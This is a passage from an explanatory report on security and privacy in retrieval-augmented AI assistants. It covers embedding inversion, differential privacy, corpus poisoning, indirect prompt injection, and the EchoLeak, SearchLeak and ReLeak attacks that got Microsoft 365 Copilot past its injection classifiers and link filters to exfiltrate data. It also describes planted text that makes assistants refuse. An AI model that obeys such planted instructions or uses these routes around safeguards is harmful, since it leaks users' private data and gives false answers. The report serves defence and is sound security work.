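The attack classifies 94.65 per cent of all documents correctly, but answering "no" every time would be correct for 99 per cent. Researchers often test on equal numbers of members and non-members. On such a test, 92 per cent of the attack's positive results would be correct.

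Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. It averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms, so the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate is more informative for a firm. If the attack above raised false alarms for only 0.1 per cent of non-members, 86 per cent of its positives would be correct. The supplier can also trust a positive result more than someone who tests thousands of documents can, because he already has good reason to think that the letter is there.

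Permission filters prevent the attack if they keep the search from reaching the document. Otherwise, the firm could refuse questions that quote long stretches of a stored document, but the refusal would confirm that the document is there. A length limit on every question avoids this.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

A thief who obtains stored embeddings from a badly secured backup can read the original passages directly if the backup also contains them, as many indexes do. Reconstructing text from embeddings matters when the two are stored separately, for example when an outside search provider was supposed to receive only the embeddings.

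An embedding is not a one-way code. *ctELM* (2026) explains how Vec2Text, a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, turns an embedding back into text:

1. A language model trained for the purpose, the inverter, receives the stolen vector and guesses the text.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of this guess with the same embedding model.
3. A second trained model, the corrector, receives the stolen vector, the guess and the guess's vector, and writes a better guess.
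4. The second and third steps repeat until the two vectors are very close.

If *e* is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the guess after *t* rounds, the correction is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = corrector(e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾))

The method works because an embedding model that is good at search has to give different texts different vectors. With enough rounds of correction, the method accurately recovers short texts. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, credits these repeated corrections with overcoming the limits of earlier methods, which tried to reconstruct the text in a single step.

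Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two commercial embedding models. They tested 800 texts from each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack exactly recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones, ignoring capitalization and spacing. A stored passage of 400 tokens is perhaps 20 times as long, so these rates are weak evidence about whole passages. They also exclude reconstructions with even one wrong word, which may still contain a patient's name. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovers such details, and they caution that a different attack might rank the models differently.

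### Unknown embedding models

Training an inverter for one embedding model takes a lot of data. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), for example, used up to 7 million texts. Later attacks need much less data, including two described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026).

In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a text generator on public data to turn vectors from their own embedding model back into text. The attacker then learns a matrix *W* that translates the victim model's vector *v* for a text into an approximation of the attacker model's vector *a* for the same text, so that Wv ≈ a. The generator turns the translated vectors into text. This works if the two models arrange meanings in a similar way, which is plausible because developers train both to place similar texts close together.

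Zero2Text needs neither further generator training nor leaked text-vector pairs. An existing language model proposes sentences, and the attacker sends some of them to the victim's embedding model. The attack uses the returned vectors to improve a linear map between the two sets of vectors. It then scores new sentences with this map and keeps the best ones.

Neither method requires knowledge of the embedding model's internal design, but all the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* surveys require something besides the stolen vectors, either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts paired with their vectors. This requirement gives little protection if the firm uses a commercial model that anyone can call for a small fee. It gives more if the firm runs its own model and lets only its retriever call it. The embedding service then needs the same authentication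 and rate limits as the language model.

A firm can also add random noise to the vectors. *TextCrafter* (2025) notes that stronger noise lowers the risk of reconstruction but may also lower accuracy. In retrieval, noise that hides the words of a repair note may also move its vector away from the questions it answers. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes an attack that trains a model to remove the noise and then reconstructs the text from the cleaned vector. A defence tested only against the original Vec2Text may therefore look stronger than it is.

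### Encrypted retrieval

Ordinary encryption protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also gets the key. But the search server usually has to decrypt the vectors before it can compare them with a question, so anyone who takes control of the running server can copy them.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Some schemes let the server compute the dot product of a question's plain vector and a passage's encrypted one. The resulting score is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. With 100,000 passages and 1,000 entries per vector, each question takes 100 million multiplications, all far slower than ordinary ones. Searching only the nearest clusters would reduce the work, but it would reveal to the server which clusters each question concerns. If the question must be hidden from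 the server, it has to be encrypted too, which adds more computation.

None of this protects the repair notes from a client who asks questions, because the system must decrypt the selected passages to put them into the prompt. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore also tests for leaks through answers, using attacks on collections of emails, medical conversations, legal documents and financial news. A firm considering a product described as "provably secure" should ask which attacker the proof covers.

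### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a system reveals. Let *M* be a system that makes some random choices, and let *D* and *D′* be two corpora that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the answers look almost the same with or without the record. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and it limits how accurate membership inference can be. If δ is 0, the detection rate can't exceed exp(ε) times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 5 per cent false alarms, an attack can detect at most 13.6 per cent of members. The attack described above, which detects 60 per cent, would be impossible for any ε below ln(0.60/0.05) =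 2.48.

One way to achieve this in RAG is private voting:

1. Before any search, the system assigns every record to one of many separate sets by a fixed rule.
2. For each question, it retrieves passages within each set and runs the model once per set.
3. Each run votes for the next token of the answer.
4. The system counts the votes and makes a random choice that favours tokens with more votes.
5. It adds the chosen token to every prompt and repeats the vote for the next one.

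Changing one record can change only one set's vote. If n(t) is the number of votes for token *t*, the system can choose *t* with probability proportional to exp(ε × n(t) / 2). One changed vote alters each count by at most 1, so the choice is ε-differentially private with δ = 0.

The privacy loss adds up over tokens. In the simplest accounting, 100 tokens at ε = 0.1 each use up a privacy budget of 10. The following calculation assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens, and sets that all agree on every token. The full answer must match their votes with a probability of 99 per cent.

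| ε per token | ε for the whole answer | Sets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 401 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4,006 |

A total of 10 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000, so it guarantees very little. A total of 1 gives a meaningful guarantee, but it requires 4,006 model runs for every token, and each set must contain relevant passages. With fewer sets, the random choice often picks a token that received no votes, and the answer becomes nonsense. Short answers and a small list of permitted tokens considerably reduce the number of runs needed. A system can also save budget by letting the model write common words without any passages, but it must then decide privately when the passages are needed.

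Every further question uses more of the privacy budget. After 1,000 questions at ε = 1 each, the simple total is 1,000. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but they still grow, so the system must eventually stop answering from those records to keep the guarantee useful. The firm must also decide what counts as one record. If a client has 20 repair notes in different sets, a guarantee for a single note protects the client less well than it protects the note. The firm can solve this by putting all of a client's notes into the same set.

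Besides adding random errors, private voting tends to hide rare facts. If thousands of notes recommend draining the pump, the votes will agree and the answer can include the advice. But a fact that appears in only one record gets only one vote, and differential privacy is meant to hide such facts. Private voting therefore works much better for the maintenance assistant than for the project manager who asks when the Heron pumps arrive.

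### Synthetic replacement corpora

Private voting uses up some of the privacy budget with every question. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) instead proposes replacing the private corpus with artificial documents. A language model might read a firm's repair notes and write new ones about invented clients, with the same faults and remedies. The assistant could then search only the artificial notes, so neither a cleverly worded question nor a stolen embedding could directly expose the originals.

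The protection depends on how the firm produces the artificial notes. A model that rewrites one note at a time may carry over an unusual fault, a date or even a name, and anyone who knows the client could recognise the case. If the firm generates the notes with differential privacy, it uses its privacy budget once. Clients can then ask any number of questions without using up more of it, because processing a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee. But the notes will mostly contain common patterns and may leave out rare faults.

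Bodea and colleagues found that researchers have proposed more protections for RAG than have matured. A firm that wants to try a synthetic corpus should first compare answers drawn from it with answers drawn from the original notes, particularly for rare faults. The firm can't use a synthetic corpus for the Heron schedule, because invented delivery dates would produce wrong answers.

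## False facts and hidden instructions in planted documents

An attacker who wants to extract text from an assistant has to question it himself, but one who plants a document can wait for employees to ask the questions. In the example firm, a stranger can plant a document in the mail index by sending an email, and a contractor can save one in his project files. Researchers call the attack corpus poisoning if the document contains false or misleading content that changes the system's answers, and indirect prompt injection if it contains instructions that the model follows as though its user or operator had given them.

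### What a planted document has to achieve

A planted document can cause harm only if the retriever selects it for somebody's question and its text then changes what the model writes or does. Those two steps are enough to spread a false fact, because the wrong answer is the harm. An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a way to send it outside the firm, since the answer normally goes to the employee who asked.

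The chance of a theft on any one question is therefore a product:

P(theft) = P(retrieved) × P(model complies | retrieved) × P(data gets out | model complies)

Suppose the retriever selects a stranger's email for half of an employee's questions about a supplier, the model follows the email's instructions 40 per cent of the time, and one in ten of those attempts gets past the controls on outgoing data. The attack then succeeds on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the questions. Because the email stays in the index, the risk grows with each question. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft over 100 questions would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. In practice they are related, because a control that blocks the first attempt will probably block the next. Reducing any of the three factors to zero prevents the theft.

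Some early attacks could get text into the prompt but couldn't make the model give a chosen answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who produced strings of meaningless characters that a retriever selected for many different questions. By contrast, an ordinary prompt injection may never reach the model, because its instruction is written without regard to the retriever.

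Permission filters limit whose answers a planted document can affect. If the search runs under the user's identity, a planted email can change only the recipient's answers, while a planted project file can affect everyone on the project. But employees also move documents between mailboxes and shared folders. An HR officer who files a job applicant's CV copies a stranger's text into the HR folder. When someone in purchasing saves a supplier's attachment to a project drive, it can reach the whole team, and the index may record the employee as its author.

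### PoisonedRAG

In the attack that Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses *M* target questions and a wrong answer for each. One of their examples is the question of who runs OpenAI, with "Tim Cook" as the chosen answer. The attacker then adds a set of passages Γ to the corpus *D*. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions that receive the chosen answer:

ASR = (1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

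Here Qᵢ is a target question and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker chose for it. E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of passages the retriever selects from the corpus D and the planted passages Γ combined. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the chosen answer and 0 otherwise.

From this formula the researchers derive a retrieval condition and a generation condition for each planted passage *P*:

- P ∈ E(Q, D ∪ Γ): the retriever selects the passage for the target question.
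- LLM(Q, P) = R: the model gives the wrong answer when *P* is the only passage it receives.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer, while one written only to persuade the model might match the question poorly. The researchers therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition. They call both conditions necessary, but strictly speaking only the first is. A passage that doesn't persuade the model on its own might still help do so alongside others, and even one that does might fail when the model also sees correct evidence.

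The attack planted five passages per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 genuine passages and succeeded on 97 per cent of target questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had asked Google. Five other attacks stayed below 70 per cent on the same questions. The researchers also used two other question sets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

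The five passages planted for a question made up about 0.0002 per cent of the corpus of 2.7 million. That share hardly matters, because the retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, and nearly all the others are about something else. The planted share of the prompt matters much more. Five planted passages can make up half of the evidence if the system gives the model ten passages, and all of it if the system gives only five. A large corpus therefore gives a firm little protection, though having many genuine passages that closely match the same question gives it some.

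The 97 per cent result was for an attacker who could not read the corpus or query the model or the retriever. Zou and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the retriever's parameters. They justify this setting by arguing that some products use a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default, and that security shouldn't depend on keeping a design secret.

Both settings still make the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the questions in advance and can write to the corpus. For systems that draw on Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5 per cent of its documents. For a company's private corpus, they suggest the attacker could be an insider. Both assumptions are easier to meet with the example firm's mail index, because anyone can write to it and a fraudster can guess that somebody in purchasing will eventually ask for a supplier's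 bank details. The guess doesn't have to match the employee's wording exactly, because embedding models give similar questions similar vectors.

Even so, the 97 per cent figure is a poor forecast for the firm. GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The firm's mail probably contains a dozen invoices with the right account number, and in the *MisleadQA* experiment a correct passage greatly reduced the effect of a false one. The researchers did not tune the false passages to beat the correct ones, so an attacker who did might have more success. The firm is most exposed on facts that appear in its documents once or not at all, such as a new supplier's account number, because the planted email may be the only evidence.

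### A single document

Five passages that give the same wrong answer might look odd to anyone who saw them together. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one planted passage per question. The paper reports that CorruptRAG's two variants worked better than existing attacks on several datasets. An attacker would therefore need less write access, since a single email or edited page might be enough.

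A single planted passage can't outnumber the genuine ones, so it has to be more convincing. According to Xu and colleagues, CorruptRAG and another attack, AuthChain, do this by presenting coherent evidence for the attacker's chosen answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* that AuthChain also includes signs of authority. In a firm's files, a later date or the word "revised" would serve the same purpose.

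Planted documents complicate the handling of old versions. If the Heron contractor files a report with a later delivery date, the assistant should prefer it to the first version. But if a dishonest project member files a false report marked as a revision, the same preference helps the attacker. A date written in a document is only a claim by whoever wrote it. The time the server received the file is harder to fake, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

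### Questions the attacker doesn't know

Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed set of known questions from broader attacks, in which the attacker targets unknown future questions or explores the corpus while asking questions. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 31 cover the broader kind. Those 31 include attempts to copy a corpus, such as RAGCRAWLER, so fewer than 31 concern planted documents that work on unknown questions.

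Topic-FlipRAG is one of several attacks meant to shift the stance of answers rather than change one fact. In the example firm, a manufacturer might plant documents that make the assistant favour its pumps whenever someone asks which pump to buy. This may be hard to notice, because a recommendation can be slanted without containing a false statement.

Other methods try to anticipate what people will ask:

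- GASLITE prepares passages that rank highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept.
- MIRAGE invents users with different backgrounds and generates the questions they might ask.
- UniC-RAG groups many sample questions and prepares a small set of passages that serves all of them.

Tran and colleagues point out that UniC-RAG's effectiveness depends on how well the sample represents the real questions. An outsider could probably write realistic questions about invoices, since every firm has them. Questions about Heron would be much harder to anticipate without inside knowledge, which a contractor on the project would have.

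An attacker may also want a planted document to leave most answers unchanged. In Phantom, the retriever selects the planted text only if the question contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were the name of one supplier, a firm that tested its assistant with questions about other suppliers would find nothing wrong.

A success rate on known questions can't be compared directly with one on unknown questions, because an attack with a 97 per cent success rate does no harm if nobody asks the target question. Suppose the firm's employees ask 200 questions about a supplier in a year. The retriever selects a planted document for 30 per cent of them, and the model repeats its false claim in 40 per cent of those cases. That gives 200 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24 wrong answers, a success rate of 12 per cent. This is far below 97 per cent, but one payment to the wrong account may be all the attacker wants.

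### Answers that never come

Some attackers plant text to make the assistant refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues list Blocker and MutedRAG as attacks of this kind, which they class as attacks on availability. A supplier with a history of late deliveries might want the assistant to decline questions about its record.

Making a model refuse to answer may be easier than making it give a particular false answer. Operators often have good reason to encourage models to decline when the evidence is doubtful. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that conflicts with the other documents, which can cause a refusal even if the model would not repeat the planted claim.

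The damage from a refusal depends on whether the user can find the answer elsewhere. A project manager who gets no answer about the Heron pumps can open the report herself, but a client who relies on the maintenance assistant during a flood may have no other source. Refusals can also go unreported for a long time, because people are used to assistants failing to find things. Still, an outsider has little to gain from most refusals, so the attack seems more likely to come from a competitor or an angry insider than from a thief.

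### Why a passage can act as a command

Tran and colleagues trace the study of direct prompt injection, in which the user writes the hostile instruction, to Perez and Ribeiro in 2022. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that in that demonstration, hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its operator's rules.

A language model has no firm boundary between data and commands, unlike a database engine with parameterised queries. Putting labels around retrieved passages doesn't create one, because the model processes the labels as tokens, with the same parameters as everything else.

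A complete barrier would also make retrieval useless. If *I* stands for the operator's instructions, *q* for the question and *D* for the passages, an answer *y* has probability p(y | I, q, D). This probability has to change with *D* for the passages to affect the answer. The firm wants *D* to affect which facts the answer contains but not which task the model performs, and in ordinary writing facts and instructions often appear in the same sentence.

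Suppose an employee's mailbox contains the line "Please send the revised budget to the client by Friday." If she asks what her manager wants this week, the assistant should report the request. If she asks the assistant to deal with her manager's requests, she may want it to send the budget. If a stranger wrote the line, she probably wants neither. Because the text is the same in all three cases, a filter can't handle them all correctly without information about who wrote the line and what the employee asked for.

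Zou and colleagues considered prompt injection less stealthy than their own attack, citing studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms. Later demonstrations against Copilot make this view of detectors look too optimistic, because the injected instructions resembled normal business requests and got past Microsoft's detector.

An attacker can also hide text from people while leaving it readable by software. Xu and colleagues describe the PhantomText Toolkit, which hides instructions in the step that loads documents into the system. A reviewer who checks a file on screen may then approve text that differs from what the parser extracts. Visible instructions can also go unnoticed, since few people read every email thinking about how it might affect an assistant.

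Hidden instructions can do more kinds of damage than false facts. A false account number affects answers about one supplier, but an instruction can affect anything the model can do while the passage is in its context window. In agentic retrieval, that may include searching other folders, writing files and running code. Tran and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration in which a Copilot workflow exposed text from a confidential document that should no longer have been available. They treat it as a confused deputy problem.

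The effects can also outlast the conversation. Some agents store notes about past tasks and retrieve them later. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in this memory to influence later plans or actions. If the firm's assistant reads a planted email and stores a note based on it, deleting the email does not delete the note.

### Three demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot

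In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that data theft becomes possible when a system has access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He wrote that attacks of this type had already appeared in about a dozen products. Microsoft 365 Copilot meets the first two conditions by design, because it reads its user's files and incoming mail. Its safety therefore depends on whether the model follows a stranger's instructions and whether data can get out.

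In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks that stole data from Copilot, called EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaws in each case before the researchers published the details.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Aim Labs | Varonis Threat Labs | Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs |
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-124115, CVE-2026-124132, CVE-2026-78501 |
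| Source of the attacker's text | An email | A link | An email |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked the link | Asked Copilot an ordinary question |
| Fix | May 2025 | By mid-June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working demonstration of an attack on Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When she later asks Copilot a question and the retriever selects that email, the instructions enter the prompt. Copilot then puts private information into the web address of an image in its answer. Her browser automatically requests the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

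The researchers called the attack zero-click because the recipient doesn't have to open the email or click on anything (SiliconANGLE, 2025), though she does have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume only that she does so occasionally, for example to summarise recent mail, and that the email gets past the spam filter. Both assumptions are modest, since the email contains only text and no malicious attachment.

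Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack, and each relied on an assumption that proved wrong:

- A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. It relied on such instructions looking different from ordinary mail, but the researchers wrote theirs as a request to the human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative notation.
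- A browser policy allowed images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere, so the service passed the request on to the attacker.

The email also led Copilot not to cite it as a source. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image. Source labels offer limited protection here because the model writes them and the attacker can influence the model.

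Aim Labs called the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation caused the model to use internal data for an outsider's purposes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers attributed this to design flaws typical of RAG assistants. The permission checks could all work correctly during the attack because Copilot was reading files the employee was allowed to read, so the attacker benefited from her permissions without having an account.

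Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a commercial product in use. They report no thefts by criminals. They write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then, but the dozen earlier products Willison listed suggest that specialists, at least, had good warning. EchoLeak was new mainly because it worked in a widely used office assistant without the user clicking anything.

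### SearchLeak

Dolev Taler of Varonis, a data-security company, demonstrated SearchLeak, an attack that needed no planted document (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's own search page, with the search text already in the address. When she clicked, Copilot treated this text as her request and followed the instructions in it.

The first assumption to fail was that a question from a logged-in user's browser reflects what the user wants. Authentication worked correctly, since the request did come from her browser. Web developers know a similar problem as cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in. The problem was more serious in Copilot because the request could be any instruction in plain English.

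Two further assumptions concerned how data could leave Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Microsoft made Copilot's output harmless only after the model had finished writing it. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it could request an image before the safeguard acted. The browser policy also allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetched pictures from addresses it received, so it could pass the data to the attacker, much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

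The attack could reach anything Copilot could find for the victim, including calendar entries and files. The most urgent targets were one-time login codes and password-reset links, because they may stay valid for several minutes. The link led to a microsoft.com address, so filters that check links by domain were unlikely to block it.

Sources give different severity scores for the flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports 7.5 out of 10 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 6.5 from Microsoft. The Next Web checked both records and found 6.5 in each. Microsoft still rated the flaw critical on its own scale. The score is lower than EchoLeak's 9.3 partly because the victim has to click a link, though that is a modest obstacle when the link looks genuine.

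Taler had used the same one-click technique before, in an attack called Reprompt on the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft received a report of Reprompt in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026. SearchLeak then worked on the business version despite its additional safeguards.

For the example firm, SearchLeak shows that controls on documents can't cover every source of hostile text. The instruction arrived as the user's question, so screening every email and file before indexing would not have stopped it.

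### ReLeak

Aim Labs later became Cato AI Labs, part of the network-security company Cato Networks, and returned to Copilot a year after EchoLeak. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three new zero-click attacks, each of which began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the instructions got past Microsoft's injection safeguards by looking like legitimate requests. The classifier therefore failed in much the same way as it had in 2025.

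The attacks differed in how the data got out. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, published by the Russian news site SecurityLab.

The first attack used an image in Copilot's answer to send the data out through Bing. It worked without a click, unlike SearchLeak, which had used a similar channel. The defense again failed because it assumed that a trusted service would not forward data to an untrusted one.

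The second used files that Copilot created in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Copilot placed a link containing private data in a new Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and fetched the link. In tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Checking the answers on the user's screen could not have prevented this, because the data left through the file.

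The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that this environment neither sends nor receives network traffic. The researchers broke this isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was later raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

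Copilot had gained the abilities to create files and run code so that it could do more useful work, but each also gave an attacker who controlled its instructions another possible way to get data out. A firm that adds tools to its own assistant faces the same trade-off, and safeguards designed for a chat window may not cover the new tools.

### Evidence of real attacks

There is no public evidence that criminals used any of these flaws. SiliconANGLE and The Next Web report that Microsoft found no signs of malicious use of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Antipov reports that, as of 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs knew of no real attacks using ReLeak and no customers affected by it.

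Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than Cato AI Labs's because Microsoft runs the servers involved and can search its logs for suspicious requests, provided it has kept them long enough. Cato AI Labs knows of no victims, but it can't inspect the activity of all Copilot customers. Victims would have had little to report, because EchoLeak left at most a broken image and the second ReLeak attack took effect after the conversation had ended.

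The flaws also remained open after the researchers reported them. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. It received the ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and released the last fix on 15 November, at least 87 days after that flaw was reported. Anyone else who found the flaws in that time could have exploited them.

Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato AI Labs used AI agents, under human supervision, to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Criminals could automate the same work, so the firm can take only limited reassurance about the following year from a lack of known attacks up to December 2026.

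## Limiting what a planted document can do

The example firm has four chances to stop a planted email: when software adds it to the index, when the retriever selects it, when the model reads it, and when data leaves the system. Research on defences has concentrated on retrieval and generation. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four focus mainly on protecting the corpus, although 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that start there. Another 12 focus on defences during retrieval, 21 on defences after it, and 19 on protecting private text.

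### Source checks and provenance

The simplest control is to index less. The firm could keep mail from unknown senders in a separate index that the assistant searches only when an employee asks it to. A stranger's message would no longer appear in an ordinary answer about a supplier's bank details.

Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address, and the indexing software can store the result with each passage. This check can detect a forged supplier address, but not a message sent from a similar-looking domain or from a supplier's mailbox that someone has broken into. The software can also find text that people can't see by turning each page into an image, running character recognition on it and comparing the result with the parser's output.

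A provenance record shows where a document came from and what has happened to it since. When an employee saves a supplier's attachment to a project drive, the record should still name the supplier as the source and add the employee as the person who filed it. Otherwise the system may treat an outsider's text as a trusted colleague's work. Context notes, graph descriptions and an agent's stored memories need provenance records too.

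Xu and colleagues list two research systems for this purpose. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. A digital signature can prove that a supplier's system issued an invoice and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the account number is right, because a dishonest supplier, or a thief with access to the supplier's system, can sign an invoice with a false one.

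### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Suppose someone in purchasing reports that the assistant gave her a wrong account number. The firm has to find the passage responsible, along with any others that would take its place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which they describe as the first traceback system for RAG. It works in a loop:

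1. The system retrieves the passages for the reported question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage led to the wrong answer. Its prompt tells it to disregard its own background knowledge.
3. The system removes the passages that the model blames and searches again.
4. The loop ends when the system has found as many harmless passages as a normal prompt would contain.

The repeated search is necessary because removing five planted passages may let a sixth into the results.

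Some of the same researchers later criticised this method. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report that RAGForensics relies on an obvious match between the passage and the answer, and fails when an attacker disguises the connection. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, ranks the passages by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in batches. It stops once half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first two batches of five produce it and the next two don't, the system examines 20 passages. It then gives each passage *u* a responsibility score:

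R(u) = [E(u) + S(u) + G(u)] / 3

- E(u) is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question.
- S(u) measures how well a language model can predict the question from the passage.
- G(u) measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question.

The system puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them. It then clusters the passages into two groups and flags the group with the higher scores. The researchers tested it against 15 attacks on seven datasets and report high accuracy throughout. But one group will score higher even when nobody has planted anything, so the firm has to establish separately whether there was an attack.

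The cause that tracing finds may not be malicious. If a project manager complains that the assistant gave the old date for the Heron pumps, the trace will lead to the contractor's first report, which was correct when he wrote it. Both systems also assume that users report errors honestly. A dishonest project member could report a correct answer as wrong, hoping the firm will delete the genuine report behind it. The firm should therefore hide a suspected passage from searches until someone has checked it, and keep the original.

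Removing a whole passage may also discard useful text, for instance if an attacker has changed one number in a long supplier agreement. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) present RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the exact words responsible for an error. It logs the full prompt for every answer. When someone flags an answer, the system hides parts of the logged passages and runs the model again to see whether the error disappears. It narrows the search from passages to sentences, then to phrases and characters. To limit computation, each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 shorter stretches of text.

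Cui and Liu measured how closely the flagged text matched the planted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They adapted the other three methods to flag short stretches of text. The table gives the range across five attacks, averaged over four open-weight models.

| Method | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0.77–0.95 |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 0.38–0.70 |
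| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |
| Perplexity filter, adapted | 0.31–0.51 | 0.25–0.48 |

The test favors RAGCharacter because it covers only wrong answers whose wording appears in a retrieved passage. A slanted recommendation would be harder to trace. RAGCharacter also requires the firm to keep complete prompts, including their private text, so the logs need the same access rules and deletion procedures as the documents.

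### Filters that look for unusual text

Many retrieval filters assume that planted text differs from genuine text in some measurable way. One common measure is perplexity, which shows how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. For a passage of *n* tokens, the formula is:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 0.001. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text can therefore catch the strings of meaningless characters used in some early attacks, but it is much less useful against a fluent email with a false account number. Cui and Liu point out that newer attacks can generate readable text that ranks highly and steers the answer.

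Another filter flags passages whose embedding vectors are unusually long, because some attacks produce such vectors. Zhang and colleagues compared it with RAGOrigin, setting the length limit from 1,000 random genuine texts. On Natural Questions, the filter missed 60 per cent of the passages planted by the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the genuine passages it examined. It missed every passage from two attacks that cause refusals. The filter can't detect anything if the embedding model scales all vectors to length 1, as most current ones do.

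Other methods compare passages with each other. TrustRAG groups similar passages into clusters, and GRADA looks for passages with few connections to the rest. Both can reveal a group of near-identical fakes or a claim with little support. But a new supplier's genuine account number may also appear in only one email, so a filter that removes poorly supported claims could remove the right answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that many of these defences are weaker against text that reads well and fits the corpus. They recommend relying more on provenance, patterns across several questions and how much a passage changes the answer, none of which depends on the attacker's writing style.

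### Giving sources different weights

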